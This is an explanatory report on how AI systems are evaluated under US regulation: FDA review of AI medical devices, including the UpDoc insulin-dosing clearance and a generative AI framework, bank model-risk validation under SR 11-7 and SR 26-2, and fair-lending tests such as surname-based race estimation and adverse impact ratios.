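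Every test case also needs a correct answer, called the reference standard, to compare with the model's output. For a skin lesion this might be a biopsy. For a lung nodule it is often the majority opinion of several radiologists who read the scan without seeing the software's result. The study can only measure agreement with this standard. If all the radiologists miss a faint nodule and the software finds it, the study records a false alarm.

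Software that assists a doctor may need a further study, in which doctors read the same cases with and without it. Doctors may accept the software's mistakes or overrule its correct answers, so software that performs well on its own may not improve their readings.

### A worked example

Suppose a manufacturer tests software that looks for diabetic eye disease. The test set has 1,000 patients, and a panel of eye specialists finds the disease in 200 of them.

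| Software's result | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Negative | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this table a confusion matrix. The software's sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease that it flags, which is 180 out of 200, or 90 percent. Its specificity is the share of patients without the disease that it does not flag, which is 720 out of 800, also 90 percent. The maker can usually raise one only by lowering the other. If the maker lowers the threshold for a positive result, the software will catch some of the 20 missed patients but raise more false alarms.

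A patient who tests positive will want to know how likely it is that they have the disease. This is the positive predictive value, and in the test set it is 180 out of 260, or 69 percent. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, it depends directly on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

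Prevalence in the test set was 20 percent. Makers often include extra patients with the disease, because otherwise they would need a far larger study to measure sensitivity. Suppose a clinic uses the software to screen people of whom only 2 percent have the disease. Out of 1,000 people, 20 have it and the software flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 who don't. The positive predictive value is now 18 out of 116, or about 16 percent, although the software is the same. Most positive results are false, and the clinic has to pay for the follow-up appointments. The share of negative results that are correct rises from 97 to nearly 100 percent.

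An overall figure can also hide a weakness in one group. Suppose 30 of the 200 patients with the disease have dark irises, and the software detects only 22 of them. Its sensitivity is 73 percent in that group and 93 percent in the other 170, so overall sensitivity is still 90 percent. With just 30 patients, the true figure for the group could plausibly be from about 56 to 86 percent. To get a useful result for a subgroup, a maker has to recruit enough patients from it. In its draft guidance, FDA asks for results by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity, and the site and equipment can affect results as much.

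The label then has to give users the information they need to apply these results. It should identify the intended patients and users, compatible equipment, the people in the test set, the measured performance and the known limitations. A clinic that knows how common the condition is among its patients can use a good label to do the calculation above.

### How many devices, and how much evidence

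FDA publishes a list of AI devices it has authorized. The September 4, 2026 update had 1,614 entries, with decisions up to June 29, according to IntuitionLabs. The number of authorizations per year rose from 226 in 2023 to 335 in 2025. IntuitionLabs sorted the entries by submission number and found that 1,553, or 96.2 percent, went through the 510(k) route. Another 40 took the De Novo route, and 21 had premarket approval.

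About three-quarters of the devices are for radiology. Pouyan Golshani, a radiologist at Kaiser Permanente, and colleagues analyzed the 1,430 devices on the list with decisions through 2025. They found 1,094 under FDA's radiology panel, nine under pathology and none under psychiatry, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

FDA's list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, is incomplete. FDA says it finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and device classifications. The agency also adds devices late, so totals for past years keep rising.

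Few of these devices have published evidence that they improve patients' health. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and medical journals for every AI device authorized through December 5, 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, 12 had posted results, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or hospital readmission. An earlier review of 691 devices, which IntuitionLabs cites, found that 1.6 percent reported data from a randomized trial.

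The other devices may still have been tested. Makers submit unpublished test results to FDA, and the agency says its public summaries omit most of the information in an application. Some devices also don't need an outcome trial. If software makes an MRI scan faster and radiologists can see that the images are just as good, a study of deaths would add nothing. The lack of outcome trials matters more for software that predicts which patients will deteriorate, because a correct prediction helps only if someone acts on it and the treatment works.

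The 510(k) route explains part of the gap. A maker has to show that its device is equivalent to an already marketed device, called the predicate, but can do so without showing that the predicate helped patients. Lunde lists this reliance on predicates among the barriers to better studies, along with poor financial incentives and the difficulty of running trials at several centers.

### UpDoc

On June 25, 2026, the California company UpDoc announced what it called the first FDA-cleared clinical AI platform for real-time patient care. The company said the product used large language models to talk to patients. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) traced the claim to clearance K253281, dated December 23, 2025, but could not rule out a newer clearance at the time. By August, Innolitics was citing K253281 as proof that a narrow language-model function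 could be cleared through the 510(k) route.

FDA cleared a much more limited product than the announcement suggests. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, UpDoc is prescription software that gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. It has a web portal for clinicians, a phone app for patients, and a cloud application that contains a "Conversation Service" and a separate "Clinical Service".

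The clinician uses the portal to choose the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, insulin taken and symptoms by typing, speaking or chatting with the "UpDoc Agent". The software applies the clinician's rule to those data to calculate the next dose, and the patient receives the instruction in the app.

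According to the company's summary, which accompanies the clearance letter from FDA (2025), the software limits any one dose change to 20 percent by default, but the clinician can set a different limit. Repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. The software doesn't interpret symptoms. If a patient reports a symptom that the clinician's protocol covers, the software follows the protocol, which may change the dose. Otherwise, it locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

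UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator from Hygieia that patients operate with a keypad. FDA accepted that both products had the same intended use and that UpDoc's voice and chat interface did not prevent equivalence. It put UpDoc in the category for drug-dose calculators, which falls under a regulation for lung-function calculators. The review took 85 days.

UpDoc submitted modest evidence, consisting of software tests, cybersecurity tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. FDA's summary lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". Innolitics traces the product's clinical origins to an earlier randomized trial, run by Stanford researchers, of a voice-based system for managing insulin, but UpDoc's summary states that no clinical testing was performed for the submission.

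Neither document mentions a language model, which may be another reason the government counted no generative AI devices. The omission also shows a weakness in FDA's list, since a search for AI-related terms could easily miss a product like this one.

A fixed rule sets the dose, so the language model shouldn't be able to invent one, but it could still record the wrong facts. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the software stores 150, the rule will calculate the dose from the wrong number. Innolitics identifies this as the main risk of the design. Neither public document gives an error rate for the conversation service.

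FDA did not authorize UpDoc to diagnose symptoms, choose a treatment strategy or manage type 1 diabetes. The cleared indications also do not include the broader "care coordination" described in the June announcement. FDA cleared the device with a change control plan. Every change made under the plan must keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same dose.

### A discussion paper on generative AI

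UpDoc fits the existing system because FDA can review its dose rule like any other program. A model that generates its own answers to patients is harder to review, since nobody can list every question it might receive or every answer it might give. Digital Health Insights quotes FDA as conceding that methods developed for software with fixed outputs "may not be appropriate for GenAI-enabled devices".

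That passage comes from the August 2026 discussion paper, which is not guidance. FDA says the paper does not address whether the agency has legal authority for the approaches discussed. Formal policy may follow. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

FDA starts with a grid for judging risk, which Innolitics describes in detail. One axis measures how independently a function acts, from giving general information, to steering the user toward an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, but advice on adjusting insulin or on whether chest pain needs an emergency visit ranks high, even though the software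 only provides information. A system that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

FDA would look at what the output does in practice, so a maker could not lower its device's risk by adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm recommendation. FDA may rate functions for patients as riskier than the same functions for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot an error. Reviewers would also consider how a long conversation might drift from general information into advice. Unnecessary alarm also counts as a harm, so a chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency room would fail.

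A device's position on the grid would determine how much testing it needs. FDA bases its proposed approach on how medicine assesses doctors, who pass examinations and work under supervision but aren't tested on every possible case. The maker would begin with benchmarking, which means running large numbers of test cases through the finished product outside the clinic. FDA proposes ten elements, and a maker would use those that suit its device.

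| Element | What the tests would probe |
|---|---|
| Recognizing emergencies | Whether the device escalates in time, without doing so too often |
| Staying in scope | Resistance to manipulation and drift, without refusing proper requests |
| Handling uncertainty | Whether it admits doubt and defers to a clinician |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
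| Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, no premature conclusions |
| Working with numbers | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Communication | Plain and considerate language that doesn't encourage overreliance |
| Reliability | Stable answers when testers repeat or rephrase a question |
| Performance across groups | Differences by demographics, dialect, accent and literacy |
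| Agentic ability | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, human approval before irreversible steps |

Benchmarks alone may not show how a device performs with real patients, so FDA would add "clinical confirmation". The paper lists five kinds, in rising order of rigor and patient exposure:

1. The maker runs the device on records of past patients.
2. The device runs alongside real care, but nobody treating the patient sees its output.
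3. Actors play patients with scripted conditions.
4. Clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
5. The maker runs a prospective study, which may be a randomized trial.

Lower-risk devices could need only the first items in this list. For questions with no single right answer, the comparison might be with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician.

If FDA had applied this scheme to UpDoc, the company might have had to show much more about the conversation itself. Insulin advice ranks high on the grid, and the elements on emergencies, numbers and accents concern errors that a fixed dosing rule can't prevent.

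### The argument over testing less before sale

If FDA accepts less certainty before a device is sold, it might expect makers to repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for changes in the device's inputs or performance.

Innolitics makes the strongest case for this trade. A study before sale tests one version of the product on one group of patients, months before launch, and a small company must pay for it before it has any revenue. Monitoring covers the patients who actually use the device and continues after the study would have ended. Innolitics has an interest in this policy, which it has argued for since 2024, because it sells regulatory services to device makers. Its point about the limits of a single study is still right, as the earlier example of prevalence shows.

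FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. One dispute is over who would do the extra work. Groups representing health care providers want FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). If FDA moves testing from the maker's study to everyday care without assigning the work, hospitals will end up doing it, and many small ones can't. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should ensure their products keep working well but that "that's not always happening". Owens still welcomed FDA's focus on monitoring because she considers current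 standards too loose.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes in principle but asks FDA to refine them, warning that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful products and discourage investment. It also asks FDA to clarify that the framework doesn't cover software outside the legal definition of a device.

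FDA acknowledges that public benchmark questions may already be in a model's training data, in which case a high score partly measures memory. Passing an examination is also weaker evidence of competence for a language model than for a doctor. People who answer the hard questions can nearly always handle the easy ones, but a language model may pass and then fail on a simple question in unusual wording. FDA would allow another language model to grade the answers if it were qualified and independent of both the device maker and the model developer. That would make testing much cheaper, but two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

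Rare errors are hard to catch either before or after sale. Suppose a chatbot wrongly reassures a seriously ill patient once in every 10,000 conversations. A study of 1,000 conversations before sale would have about a 10 percent chance of including such an error. After sale, the chatbot might hold 100,000 conversations a month and make ten of these errors. Clinicians who reviewed a random 1,000 conversations each month would take ten months, on average, to find the first error, and by then the chatbot would have wrongly reassured about 100 patients. Monitoring would work better if reviewers concentrated on risky conversations or checked what happened to the patients later, but a company that runs a chatbot often has no access to patients' hospital records. The case for the trade is therefore much stronger for devices whose errors someone can soon see, such as a tool that drafts reports for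 a radiologist to correct.

FDA is already trying something similar on a small scale. Its TEMPO pilot lets companies collect real-world data on digital health devices without the usual authorization before sale, MedTech Dive reports. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone.

The agency is also paying for better monitoring of AI devices in general. *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a contract with ECRI, a nonprofit that studies medical safety. ECRI will recruit hospitals to supply 12 months of data, test selected devices in its own laboratory and publish the results on a public dashboard. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said a device that tests well before sale may perform very differently across hospitals and patient groups.

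## Checking a credit model inside a bank

No regulator reviews a credit model before a bank starts to use it, so the bank's own staff do most of the checking. They worked from SR 11-7 from 2011 until April 2026, when SR 26-2 replaced it, and many of their methods still come from the older guidance.

### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

SR 11-7 was a cover letter for a 21-page text, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The agencies saw model risk as coming from errors in a model or from misuse of a sound one, such as scoring car loans with a model developed on credit card customers. OCC guidance from 2000 had concentrated on validation, and the 2011 text also covered how banks develop, use and govern their models.

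A bank first needed an inventory of the models it was using, was developing or had recently retired. A large bank may have hundreds of models, and one model's output is often another's input. If the bank learns that a credit bureau sent it faulty data, it has to know which models used the data.

The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. According to the agencies, this depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the model's launch has a reason to approve it, and one who doesn't understand the mathematics will miss errors. Even a competent validator can't get errors fixed if the head of lending can ignore them. The agencies therefore generally wanted validators who had no part in developing or using the model and no stake in the result.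 If validators found serious deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until the deficiencies were fixed.

Validation began with the model's conceptual soundness. The validator reviewed the design, data and assumptions and compared them with published research and industry practice. The validator might also change one input slightly to see how much the output moved. If an extra $10 of monthly income doubles an applicant's predicted risk of default, the model is unstable.

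Next came outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with actual outcomes. One form is back-testing, in which the validator makes this comparison over a period that the developers did not use. The agencies did not accept a sample held back from the development data as a substitute. Such a sample reflects the same economic conditions as the rest of the data, so a model built on loans from a boom can pass a test on held-back loans from the same boom.

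Staff then monitored the model for as long as the bank used it. They checked the data feeds and code, compared the results with another model or with credit bureau data, and tracked overrides, where employees reversed the model's result. If loan officers often overrule a model and turn out to be right, the model probably needs revision. The bank was to review each model at least once a year, although a review could simply confirm earlier work.

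### Why banks used it for machine learning

The agencies wrote SR 11-7 before most banks used machine learning for credit, but its definition of a model was even broader than the one in SR 26-2. It covered both a formula with ten variables and a neural network that estimates the chance of default, so the agencies did not have to amend the guidance to include machine learning.

The existing tests also worked well for machine learning models. A back-test requires only a model's predictions and the actual outcomes, so it works even if no one can explain the model's parameters. Large banks already had validation teams, model inventories and committees, and could treat a machine learning model like any other model.

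The industry largely accepted this arrangement. In comments to the White House science office, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group for retail banks, supported applying the model risk guidance's principles to banks' adoption of AI. It asked regulators to clarify how the principles apply and preferred "tactical, common-sense enhancements" to a complete overhaul.

Validators found the conceptual soundness of machine learning models difficult to assess. A traditional credit analyst chooses each variable for a reason and can defend the choice, but a machine learning model may combine hundreds of variables in ways that no economic theory predicts.

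### What changed in April 2026

SR 26-2 keeps the structure of the earlier guidance but leaves more to each bank's judgment. The 2011 text repeatedly states what banks "should" do, while in 2026 the agencies mostly described what "sound practice involves."

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| How much checking a model needs | More for complex models, uncertain inputs, broad use and large potential impact | Depends largely on materiality, which combines exposure and purpose |
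| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Common industry practice |
| Independence | Validators generally have no role in development or use | Enough independence to stay objective; rigor matters more than the organization chart |
| Conceptual soundness | Compare design with theory, research and industry practice | Interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical for some models |
| Outcomes analysis | Ongoing, with back-testing and a range of other tests | Form depends on the model's objectives, method and data |
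| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Use before full validation | Acceptable if data or other limits prevent validation, with compensating controls | Also acceptable for an urgent business need, with suitable controls |
| Serious flaws | Stop or tightly restrict use until fixed | Consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model |

A model's exposure is how much its output matters to the bank's decisions, which the bank might measure by the size of the loan portfolio. Its purpose is what the bank uses it for. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies generally regard a model as riskier if it helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may only need to identify the model, monitor its performance and notice if its use grows.

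The new approach to conceptual soundness suits machine learning better because a validator no longer has to find a theory for every variable. The validator can instead rely on an interpretability measure, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, or compare the model with a simpler one.

The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, both of which had more practical detail. The 1997 guidance had an appendix on the safety and compliance problems of credit scoring models. SR 26-2 has no section on credit scoring.

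### Validating a default model

Suppose a bank with $200 billion in assets validates a machine learning model for personal loans in late 2026. The model estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year, and its developers trained it on loans made from 2021 to 2023.

The validator starts with an interpretability measure and finds that a blank employment field lowers an applicant's predicted risk. Branch staff used to leave the field blank for long-standing customers, who rarely defaulted. Online applicants leave it blank for other reasons, so the developers remove the field and retrain the model.

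The validator then runs an out-of-time test on 20,000 loans from the first half of 2025, which now have a full year of repayment data. The validator first checks how well the model ranks borrowers by risk. If the validator picks at random one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the model gives the defaulter the higher risk 79 percent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 percent, and the bank's old scorecard achieves 75 percent. The new model achieved 80 percent on held-back loans from 2021 to 2023, so its ranking is only slightly worse on the newer loans.

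A model can rank borrowers well by risk and still predict default rates that are too high or too low. The validator therefore checks the model's calibration by comparing predicted and actual default rates in each score band. The last column gives the range that would contain the actual result about 95 percent of the time if the predictions were right and each borrower defaulted independently.

| Band | Loans | Predicted rate | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Expected range |
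|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 52 | 36–64 |
| B | 5,000 | 2% | 100 | 108 | 81–119 |
| C | 4,000 | 4% | 160 | 172 | 136–184 |
| D | 3,500 | 8% | 280 | 378 | 249–311 |
| E | 2,500 | 15% | 375 | 575 | 340–410 |
| Total | 20,000 | 4.8% | 965 | 1,285 | |

Bands A to C are fine, but 23 percent of borrowers in band E defaulted, against a predicted 15 percent. A recession affects many borrowers at once, so defaults aren't independent and the true ranges are wider. Even so, a gap of 200 defaults in one band needs an explanation.

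The bank's customers may have changed. Many banks check for this with the population stability index, which compares the share of loans in each band then and now:

population stability index = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

| Band | Share in 2021–2023 | Share in 2025 | Difference | ln(new ÷ old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 25% | −0.05 | −0.182 | 0.009 |
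| B | 30% | 25% | −0.05 | −0.182 | 0.009 |
| C | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 12.5% | 17.5% | 0.05 | 0.336 | 0.017 |
| E | 7.5% | 12.5% | 0.05 | 0.511 | 0.026 |

The products add up to 0.06, which indicates little change by a common rule of thumb that sets the limit for little change at 0.10 and treats values above 0.25 as a large shift. The index measures only how borrowers are spread across the bands, so it cannot detect whether borrowers with the same score have become riskier. But the bank can calculate it as applications arrive, without waiting a year for defaults.

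The validator next breaks down bands D and E by how the customer found the bank. In 2024 the bank began to accept applications through a loan comparison website. Of the 6,000 loans in the two bands, 1,500 came from that site. The model predicted 165 defaults among them, and there were 445. Among the other 4,500 it predicted 490 and there were 508, a difference well within the range of chance. On further checks, the validator finds that many of the site's customers took loans from several lenders in the same week, before any of these debts reached the credit bureaus.

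Raising every prediction in bands D and E by about half would make the totals look right, but the bank would then overestimate the risk of the 4,500 customers the model had scored correctly, and might refuse some of them. The validator instead approves the model for every source except the website. Loan officers will decide website applications until the developers have added data on recent credit inquiries and passed a new test. The bank will calculate the stability index monthly and track how many new borrowers miss a payment within three months. The agencies recommended such "early warning" measures in 2011 for models whose outcomes take a long time to appear.

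This test includes only people who received loans from the bank, so it can't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. It also doesn't check for discrimination, which requires a separate analysis.

### What examiners can still object to

SR 26-2's promise that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism was not entirely new. A footnote cites regulations, adopted in 2021, that already barred examiners from criticizing a bank merely for departing from guidance. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism.

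The exception for violations of law and for unsafe or unsound practices is therefore important, and two of the three agencies have since narrowed it. The OCC and FDIC adopted a final rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), on August 27, 2026, and its new definition took effect on November 2. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), an unsafe or unsound practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, be likely to do so if it continues, or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

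Examiners must now meet a similar standard to issue a matter requiring attention, the notice they use to make a bank correct a problem before considering formal enforcement. They may also issue one for a violation of banking laws or regulations, according to Morgan Lewis' *OCC, FDIC Finalize New Bank Supervision Standards* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance.

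The bank in the example shows how hard this standard is to meet. Suppose it had put the flawed model into use without the out-of-time test. If each default costs $6,000, the 320 unpredicted defaults would have cost it $1.9 million. If it had made a hundred times as many loans with the same fault, it would have lost $192 million, which is less than 0.1 percent of its assets. An examiner would probably struggle to show material harm to the bank's finances, however careless the validation had been.

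When the OCC (2026) announced the rule, Comptroller Jonathan Gould said examiners must put material financial risks and substantive violations of law ahead of "policies, process, documentation, and other nonfinancial risks". The agency also proposed classifying legal violations as "substantive" or "technical" and handling the technical ones without issuing a matter requiring attention.

### Models bought from a vendor

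A bank that buys a credit model without seeing the vendor's code or data can't review the design the way it would for a model it built itself. In 2011 the agencies expected banks to apply the same principles to these models as to their own, though the process "may be somewhat modified", as quoted by RiskSpan, a consultancy that validates models.

The bank first asks the vendor for evidence about the model's design, development data, test results and limitations. RiskSpan warns that a vendor's user guide does not replace proper model documentation. A guide may explain how to install the software without disclosing that the developers used data only from mortgage customers in three states.

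The bank then tests the model from outside, which doesn't require the vendor's code. It runs several years of its past applications through the model and compares the predictions with the outcomes, as in the example above. It can also invent pairs of applicants who differ only in income or debt and check whether the scores change sensibly, or compare the results with those of a simple model of its own. Together, these tests can reveal a great deal about how the model treats the bank's own customers.

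Vendors often let a bank change a model's settings, such as the weight on recent late payments. SR 26-2 advises banks to document, justify and evaluate these changes as part of validation. Otherwise the bank may be relying on test results for a version of the model that it doesn't use.

### Language models

These outside tests work less well on a large language model, such as the one in the earlier example, which reads applicants' pay slips and bank statements and recommends approval or refusal.

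An out-of-time test may overstate how well a model predicts if the supplier trained the model on text written after the applications in the test. For example, a model trained on text from 2026 may have learned that a certain retailer went bankrupt in 2025. Given a 2024 application from one of that retailer's employees, it may recommend refusal because of a bankruptcy that had not yet happened when the employee applied.

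The output is also harder to score. A written recommendation contains no probability to compare with the default rate, and the same application may get a different answer on a second run. If that happens to 3 percent of 100,000 applications, 3,000 could be approved or refused by chance. Small differences in the layout of a bank statement might also change the answer, and a validator cannot test them all.

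The bank needs a year to learn which borrowers defaulted, but the supplier may replace the model within months, so the version tested may no longer be in use when the back-test is complete. Asking for the development data won't help much, since the supplier may not know everything the data contain.

A bank can avoid much of this difficulty by using the language model for a narrower task. If the model only copies the applicant's income from a pay slip, an employee can check the figure against the document in a minute. The bank can measure the error rate on several thousand documents in a week and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. A conventional model, which the bank can back-test, then estimates the risk of default.

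The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of November 4, introduced a framework for examiners to use when they look at banks' AI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, taken from an executive order. The OCC (2026) notes that the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2's principles already apply to other AI.

The framework has sixteen components, from data governance to vendor risk. It assesses risk by what could go wrong, how much the bank lets the system do and how closely people oversee it, and gives less weight to technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that some principles of model risk management may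 still be useful, but banks may adapt them to systems that give varying answers or that a supplier keeps updating.

The OCC's framework sets no enforceable standards, and the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably study it anyway, because it shows them what an examiner may ask. Examiners had already begun to raise AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. State regulators supervise about 79 percent of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the questions, document requests and risk tiers that their umbrella group published in September.

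The three federal agencies said they planned to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but they had apparently not done so by early December 2026, so its questions are unknown. In 2021 they issued a similar request with the CFPB, which lists it as *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They asked how financial institutions used and controlled AI, what difficulties they had and whether clarifications from regulators would help.

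### The argument over looser guidance

Supporters of SR 26-2 argue that the old system made banks too slow to adopt good models. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, contrasts SR 11-7, which was designed to fight the risk of bad models, with SR 26-2, which recognizes the risk of not using models. In the worked example, the new model ranks borrowers better than the old scorecard. Each month the bank keeps using the scorecard while the new model waits for validation, it refuses some people who would have repaid and lends to others who won't.

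In practice, some banks had also come to treat the old guidance as a set of fixed requirements. In 2025 the OCC had to tell community banks that it did not require them to validate their models every year. If a small bank's only analyst is busy with paperwork for a stable, minor model, the analyst has less time to check the model that decides the bank's loans. Materiality is a sensible way to set priorities because finding a serious fault does more good than completing every form.

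The argument against the change is that it weakens validators inside a bank. Validators cost money and delay products that other managers want to launch. Under SR 11-7, they could warn those managers that an examiner would object to a weak validation, but that warning is less persuasive now. The agencies observed in 2011 that a model's users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. They also noted that risk estimates can become too optimistic when the economy is doing well, which is when lending managers will be least patient with a validator.

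Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap the higher bar for supervisory criticism, warning that it could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. State attorneys general want Congress to reverse the regulators' approach of leaving agentic AI outside their guidance, according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must now sort out many concerns about AI by themselves, while standard insurance policies leave gaps in coverage for AI lawsuits.

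The two sides disagree mainly about whether a bank has enough reason to check its models well when no examiner insists. A bank usually does have enough reason when a model's errors could make it fail, and examiners can still act in those cases. For a minor internal forecast, it matters little whether the bank checks well. The looser approach is hardest to defend for consumer credit models, whose errors can hurt many applicants while costing a large bank very little. Poor validation of these models may never count as an unsafe practice under the new definition, so applicants must rely mostly on credit law.

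## Testing for discrimination and explaining refusals

Applicants' main protections against a lender's model come from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination and requires lenders to explain refusals. In 2026 the federal agencies that enforce the Act adopted a much narrower view of what counts as discrimination. The duty to give reasons hasn't changed, but lenders now have less official advice on how to meet it when they use a complex model.

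### Treatment, proxies and impact

A lender commits disparate treatment if it demands a higher credit score from women than from men, or if it uses applicants' religion as an input to a model. The Act makes a partial exception for age, which a lender may use in a statistically sound scoring system as long as being elderly does not count against the applicant.

A lender still violates the ban if it uses a neutral fact as a proxy for a protected trait. For example, a lender that refuses everyone from certain ZIP codes to avoid Black customers is discriminating on purpose. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel accepts this in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), which treats choosing a neutral trait because of its expected link to a protected one as intentional discrimination.

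Machine learning makes proxies harder to police, because a model can develop one that the lender's staff didn't intend and may not know about. A model with no data on race may rely on a combination of ZIP code, phone type and shopping habits that predicts default partly because it also predicts race.

Disparate impact claims cover harm without intent, and until July 2026 Regulation B recognized them under the effects test. The applicant first had to show that a particular practice disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender could then defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need, but the applicant would still win if a less disparate method would meet that need equally well. The regulation's commentary gave the example of a minimum income rule, which might exclude more women than men but would probably be lawful if the lender could show that income is related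 to creditworthiness.

### Testing without knowing applicants' race

The direct test for disparate treatment is to submit the same application twice, changing only the protected trait or something that reveals it, such as a first name. A conventional credit model receives neither, so the two scores will match, and the lender has to look for proxies among the model's inputs.

Suppose applicants with prepaid phones default at a rate of 8 percent and those with phone contracts at 5 percent. When the lender separates applicants by ethnicity, it finds that one group defaults at 9 percent with either kind of phone and everyone else at 4 percent. Phone type predicts default here only because 80 percent of prepaid users, and 20 percent of contract users, belong to the first group, so the lender should remove it from the model. Most real variables are less clear-cut because they carry some information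 about ethnicity and some about risk.

The lender can run this check only if it knows who belongs to which group. Mortgage lenders generally have to ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex, but Regulation B forbids most other lenders to ask. They estimate race instead, often with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census data on surnames and neighborhoods:

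probability of a group = (share of people with the surname who belong to the group × share of the group that lives in the neighborhood) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white. Suppose also that the applicant's neighborhood is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The probability that the applicant is Black is (0.5 × 3) ÷ (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1), or 75 percent. When the lender calculates approval rates, it can count this person as 0.75 of a Black applicant and 0.25 of a white applicant.

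Lenders have long disputed these estimates. AFSA (2018), a trade association for consumer lenders, argued that proxy methods are imperfect and tend to overstate disparities. This can happen if the lender assigns everyone to their most likely group, because the Black applicants it identifies will mostly live in segregated, often poorer neighborhoods. Weighting by probability can instead understate disparities, because part of each white applicant's result counts toward the Black approval rate and vice versa, which brings the two rates closer together. The estimates are still good enough to reveal a large gap, but a lender can't conclude much from a small one.

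### The adverse impact ratio

The usual first test for disparate impact is the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the protected group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group

Suppose a lender's model approves 42 percent of Black applicants and 60 percent of white applicants. The ratio of the approval rates is 42 ÷ 60, or 0.70. The lender's developers also build an alternative model that approves 51 percent and 59.5 percent, respectively, for a ratio of 0.86. The table shows the results of both models for the same 19,000 applicants.

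| | Current model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved, out of 1,000 | 420 (42%) | 510 (51%) |
| White applicants approved, out of 18,000 | 10,800 (60%) | 10,710 (59.5%) |
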